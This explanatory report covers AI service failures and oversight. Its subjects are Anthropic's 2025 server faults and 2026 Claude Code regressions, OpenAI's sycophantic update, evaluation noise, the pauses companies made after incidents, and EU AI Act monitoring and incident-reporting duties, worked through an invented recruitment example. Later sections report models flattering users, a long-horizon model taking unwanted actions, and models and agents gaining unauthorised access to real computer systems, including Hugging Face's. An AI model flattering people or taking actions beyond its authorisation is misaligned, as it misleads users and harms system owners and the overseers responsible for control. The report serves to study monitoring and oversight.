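| Word selection | Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

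The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how work was spread across servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were much less affected. On Amazon's, the share of requests affected peaked at 0.18%.

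About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted messages can affect that many people because each person sends many messages. For example, if each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 30% of the people who sent 45 messages would have had at least one misrouted. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

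An earlier workaround had hidden the word-selection fault. Engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that the software occasionally dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed the deeper word-selection fault, which began to affect answers.

Anthropic attributes all of these faults to the servers and software that run the model. A service's performance can therefore drift while the model stays the same. A reviewer who checked only the model's name would have seen "Sonnet 4" before and after the faults began. To find the cause, the reviewer would also need to know which server handled each request and what software and settings it was using.

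### Why routine evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to small groups first. These evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Random noise in evaluation scores can hide the effect of misrouted requests. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of an evaluation's 500 questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall score should fall by 0.16 percentage points, but its standard error is about 1.8 points. Anthropic would need about 250,000 questions for the fall to equal two standard errors. Even with 16% of requests misrouted, the 500-question score would fall by only 3.2 points, still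 less than two standard errors.

Engineers could find the fault much more easily by sending the same 500 questions to each group of servers. The scores would then be about 80% and 60%, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use, and to develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

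Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it left engineers with few examples to reproduce the faults with, so the ones users did send were particularly useful.

The faults overlapped, which made diagnosis even harder. In late August, Sonnet 4 had the routing fault, the corrupted output and perhaps the word-selection fault. When engineers fixed the corrupted output on 2 September, requests were still going to the wrong servers. Anyone looking for a single cause could have concluded from the remaining complaints that the fix had failed.

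Complaints also jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. It might have seen the connection sooner by comparing a dated list of every change with complaints sorted by model and platform.

In its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Three days later it added that one of the faults also affected Opus 3, after engineers noticed that users' complaints about that model matched a fault they had already found in Haiku 3.5.

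### Weighing complaints against good test results

OpenAI and Anthropic both made the mistake of discounting warnings that their other evidence didn't support. OpenAI gave its testers' vague doubts less weight than its users' approval. Anthropic had complaints from users, but its evaluations showed little evidence of a specific problem. OpenAI reversed its decision within days of the release, partly because it was watching for problems with a change it had just made. Anthropic took about a month to fix the first of its faults.

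Users' opinions were misleading in OpenAI's A/B test and correct in Anthropic's case, so a company can't simply decide to trust users over measurements. As with airline crews' reports, a rise in complaints may also mean only that people have become more willing to complain. The company has to ask whether its tests could have detected the problem that people describe:

Odds of a fault after a clean test = odds before the test × (chance of a clean result with the fault ÷ chance of a clean result without it)

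Suppose complaints lead an engineer to estimate a 50% chance of a fault. If a sensitive evaluation gives a clean result 20% of the time when the fault exists and 95% of the time when it does not, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 17%. An insensitive evaluation that gives a clean result 90% of the time even when the fault exists would lower the chance only to about 49%, so the engineer should keep looking.

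OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so good results in mathematics and coding were almost irrelevant to the testers' doubts. Anthropic's benchmarks were more relevant but probably too noisy. Neither company describes a threshold at which complaints trigger an investigation. Anthropic also does not say how many complaints it received, so readers can't tell whether a threshold would have started its investigation earlier.

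### Whether the promised changes worked

Anthropic had a similar failure within seven months, when users complained again in March 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. The company again found three causes, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March it reduced how much Claude reasons by default before answering, to save time. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude forgetful. On 16 April it told Claude to keep its answers short, which made Claude worse at programming.

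Staff use and evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the deletion fault from staff, and many staff were not using the public version of Claude Code. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic said that user feedback and reproducible examples posted by users ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

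The three changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. The 2025 faults lasted about 30, 8 and 10 days before Anthropic's first fix for each. These six cases do not show that Anthropic became faster at fixing problems, but they are too few to establish a trend, particularly since the change to Claude's reasoning was a deliberate trade-off.

The 2026 problems were in the products that send requests to Anthropic's servers, so they don't show that Anthropic broke its 2025 promise to test those servers continuously. The direct service for developers was unaffected. Commenting on Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) noted that the complaints reflected real problems, although the models themselves were not to blame. The promised evaluations may have worked where Anthropic used them but not caught the problems in the products. Anthropic has now promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on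 a broad set of evaluations, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

Customers' trust suffered in the meantime. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints nine days before the company published its explanation. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and others said they felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses (Fortune, 2026).

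OpenAI has better evidence of improvement, although much of it comes from the company itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) claims that an October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor.

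In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, ran a more independent check by simulating over 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI systems from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes had trouble with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The results support the claim that models have improved, but can't show whether OpenAI's new release rules caused the improvement, because the company also changed how it trained its models.

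GPT-4o remained available long after OpenAI withdrew the April update. The company planned to retire the model in August 2025 but kept it for paying customers after they protested. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Telecinco's *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026). The model still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model at that point, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*.

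On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the model in the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six metrics, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI disclosed these results, in line with its 2025 promise to explain known limitations. But it did not publish a comparison showing how much less the model flattered people, so readers cannot weigh these declines against any reduction in flattery.

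### Reviews that stopped work in 2026

Both companies used the power to stop more visibly in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone on a task for long periods. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access and monitored their use. It paused access because the model took unwanted actions that the company's evaluations had not anticipated.

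OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further, and added monitoring that covers a whole session and can pause it. It then repeated some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The repeat is a less certain test because the model did not always behave as it had the first time. OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious failure of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

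In April, before any public incident, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. The review was imperfect because staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

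In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped higher-risk training for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had resumed the tests and most of the training by the end of August. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

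These pauses had conditions for restarting, so they were corrective actions as well as emergency measures. They came after the companies' tests had failed to predict the behaviour. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated problems this severe, and said it had added evaluations for them. It also planned to work with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, on an independent review of the incidents.

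## What the EU AI Act requires after deployment

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how to monitor their models and how much to publish when something went wrong. The EU AI Act of 2024 leaves less choice to companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI in the European Union, requiring them to monitor these systems, keep records and report serious incidents. The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026, and they will now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

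National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains which systems are high-risk. Some do sensitive work in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Others are regulated products covered by Annex I that an outside body must assess, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of those products.

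The Act calls a system's intended use its "intended purpose". The provider determines it through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). If a provider limits a system to office jobs in its instructions but advertises it for every vacancy in its brochure, the provider may struggle to argue that a customer misused the system.

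### How the duties connect

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system, with procedures for monitoring and incident reports and a framework that makes managers and staff accountable. This framework is the closest the Act comes to requiring named owners for a review routine. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended Act that contains both articles.

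The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take suitable measures to follow the provider's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that control the input data must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. Deployers must also monitor the system based on the instructions, keep automatic logs for at least six months, and inform the provider where relevant.

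The provider needs this information for its own monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must plan in writing how it will actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, then carry out that plan and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. This monitoring depends heavily on the provider's instructions, because a deployer told only to "monitor performance" has little idea what to look for or send back.

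Serious incidents have stricter rules. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider reports the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, counted from when the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

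| Type of serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take suitable measures within seven days of receiving the report.

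A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties.

The requirements differ in some sectors. Article 73 requires providers of AI in medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own incident rules. Banks can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by complying with EU financial rules on internal governance. Those rules are binding, unlike the US guidance on models.

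### A recruitment system outside its instructions

In this invented example, a logistics company uses software that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview. The provider first sold it in January 2028, with instructions that cover only office jobs. In March, a site manager starts using it for warehouse jobs as well.

The provider developed the software using office workers' CVs, and the software counts gaps between jobs against applicants. Gaps are common among warehouse applicants because much of the work is seasonal. They are especially common among the women, many of whom have taken time off to care for children.

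A recruiter notices a low score for an experienced forklift driver and invites her to an interview anyway. This is a near miss. The recruiter's colleagues soon do the same for two other women, and the head of recruitment looks at the figures. For warehouse jobs, the software recommended 200 of 400 men (50%) but only 60 of 200 women (30%), a gap of more than four standard errors. At the men's rate, it would have recommended 40 more women. For office jobs, the rates were almost equal.

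| Step | Duty or choice |
|---|---|
| The recruiter overrides the score | The provider must make this possible, and the employer must give her the authority to do it |
| She records the override and her reason | Choice, unless the instructions require it |
| The employer compares the vacancies with the instructions | It must take measures to follow the instructions, but chooses how and when to check |
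| It compares the results for men and women | Choice, unless the instructions require it |
| It stops scoring warehouse applicants | Duty |
| It tells the provider | Duty if this is a serious incident, otherwise "where relevant" |
| The provider reports to the authority | Duty if this is a serious incident |
| The provider investigates and takes corrective action | Duty after a serious incident, or if the system does not comply with the Act, but the provider usually chooses the remedy |
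| Both companies check whether the remedy worked | The provider must keep monitoring, but Articles 26, 72 and 73 set no date for this check |

The employer has to stop scoring warehouse applicants because the instructions don't cover them. Article 26 separately requires it to suspend a system when use *in accordance with* the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the software also treated women unfairly in office recruitment, the employer would have to suspend it there too and inform the provider and the authority. It should therefore check the office figures before deciding that the problem is limited to warehouse recruitment.

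The employer probably remains a deployer, because it hasn't changed the software. If it had used a general-purpose chat tool to sift CVs, it might have become a provider, which has far heavier duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as one way a deployer can become a provider. A similar rule would have been relevant to the clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration, whose chat tools were not held to the US federal requirements for high-impact AI.

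It is less clear whether the 40 missing recommendations amount to a serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. But the draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to cases of significant, large-scale interference, and 40 women at one company may be too few to qualify.

The Commission would also exclude incidents caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use", though not misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. A provider that sells recruitment software to a logistics company should probably expect someone to use it to fill warehouse jobs. But if the provider successfully argued that it could not have foreseen this, it would not have to report the incident, even though the mismatch between intended and actual use caused the harm.

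Suppose the employer concludes on 3 April that this is a serious incident and tells the provider the next day. The provider has until 19 April to report it, if the authorities count from the day the provider learned of the incident. If retraining the model would make the cause harder to establish later, the provider must inform the authority before doing so. The Commission's draft mentions overwriting training data and modifying log files as changes to watch for.

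The provider might then preserve a copy of the software, stop it from scoring applicants for jobs its instructions don't cover, and ask other customers to check their vacancies. If the provider wanted to sell the system for warehouse recruitment, it would have to test the system on warehouse applicants and reassess whether the system complied with the Act.

### Whether the Act requires a combined review

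A near miss is not a serious incident under the Act because it has not led to harm. The Commission's draft confirms that the Act does not require anyone to report ordinary incidents. Lawmakers probably left out near misses deliberately, since EU laws on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure do require organisations to report some events that could have caused serious disruption.

Performance drift is also reportable only if it leads to serious harm. The Commission gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, so a drop can lead to a serious incident but isn't one by itself. The article *AI Act Incident Notification* criticises the Act's threshold for seriousness as vague compared with the OECD's.

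The boundary is particularly thin for fundamental rights, since unlawful discrimination can occur without physical or financial loss. If the logistics company rejected the 40 women because of the software, this could be reportable even if none of them would have got the job. The same fault probably would not be reportable if recruiters had corrected all 40 scores before the company rejected anyone.

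The provider could still learn of near misses through Article 72. It has to check the system's accuracy and whether people can oversee it, and corrected scores are evidence about both. The provider could instruct customers to log every corrected score and send a monthly summary. Article 26 requires deployers, including the employer, to follow the instructions and base their monitoring on them, so this would arguably make near-miss reporting a legal duty for the employer.

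Article 72 does not mention near misses, and the provider's monitoring only has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A provider could write a plan that relies on error rates and customer complaints, and may prefer to because customers might choose a competitor that asks them for less paperwork.

The articles on monitoring and oversight do not set a schedule for review meetings. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to review risks regularly, and Article 17 requires it to specify how often it tests the system, but the provider chooses the intervals. Article 26 sets an interval only for police and other law-enforcement bodies that use AI to identify people from recordings, who must report this use to the authorities every year.

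The Act comes closer to requiring a comparison of intended and actual use. An employer can hardly follow the system's instructions without knowing which vacancies staff use it for. But the employer does not have to compare the system's recommendations with recruiters' decisions, as researchers did with the risk scores in Allegheny County. Article 14 lets people override a score but does not require anyone to record the override.

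The logs may not fill this gap, because they contain events that the AI system records automatically, and the hiring decision may be recorded in a different system. An employer might also want to compare scores with how well new staff did in their first year, but it could have deleted the logs after six months. Article 26 calls for a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so an employer could reasonably keep them longer.

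The 2026 amendments allow a deployer to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias if this is strictly necessary and the deployer applies safeguards. The amended Act makes clear that this permission does not oblige the deployer to check for bias.

The provider and deployer could therefore comply without holding a combined review. The employer could keep its logs and records of overrides, the provider could analyse error rates, and they would not have to discuss this evidence together. Without that discussion, they would find it much harder to discover why warehouse applicants were getting low scores.

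### Dates and missing guidance

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

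Articles 14, 17 and 26 follow these dates, but the Omnibus did not move Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73* still gives a start date of 2 August 2026, while *Article 26* gives the new dates. The mismatch probably has little practical effect, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to say which providers would have to monitor or report.

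Many systems will remain exempt after the new dates. The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model without triggering the rules. If the recruitment software had gone on sale in November 2027, neither company in the example would have had these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

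The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt their plans to their own organisations, but those with Annex III systems may have only three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

National regulators can fill some of the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to monitoring plans that, according to Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, recommends continuous monitoring with automatic alerts, regular evaluations of performance and accuracy, and training for the people who supervise the system. A provider that followed the guide would have regular measurements to bring to a review, but would still need to arrange that review and obtain records of actual use.

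The guidance on serious incidents is also late. The Commission had to issue it by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*, 2025), and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version since. The draft still has blanks where it should give further examples, including examples of when a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable.

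Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch also argues that future incidents may escape the rules. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

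### Arguments over the delay

The European Parliament and Council said the delay was justified because technical standards were late and EU countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. A provider that follows the official standards can presume its system complies with the requirements they cover. Without those standards, it might build a monitoring system and later have to rebuild it. Regulators in different countries might also interpret the same duty differently. The Parliament and Council expected much higher costs if the original dates stood, though the Omnibus gives no estimate.

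Data Protection Report notes that in May 2026 drafts of only three of the standards were available for public comment, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. This supports the claim that many providers would not have been ready, but the EU institutions and standards bodies were responsible for much of the missing material.

The main objection is that job applicants, pupils and others affected by Annex III systems will wait 16 months longer for these protections. During that time, providers can put more systems on the market, and those systems will stay exempt unless the providers redesign them. A provider might avoid a useful redesign to keep its exemption. Uuk reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

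The delay also postpones some evidence that could improve the rules. If deployers had started keeping logs in August 2026, providers could have learned by 2027 which records helped them find faults, and the Commission could have used this experience in its template.

The case for delay is much stronger for the provider's technical duties than for the deployer's simpler ones. An employer does not need a European standard to let a recruiter override a score, or to check whether staff are using recruitment software meant for office jobs to fill warehouse jobs. But it does need clear instructions from the provider, which the Act did not yet require. The EU therefore could not have separated the two sets of duties completely, but it could have required deployers to keep their logs and follow any instructions they already had. The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the Omnibus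 as a broad pause in AI regulation, and employers can adopt these practices before December 2027.
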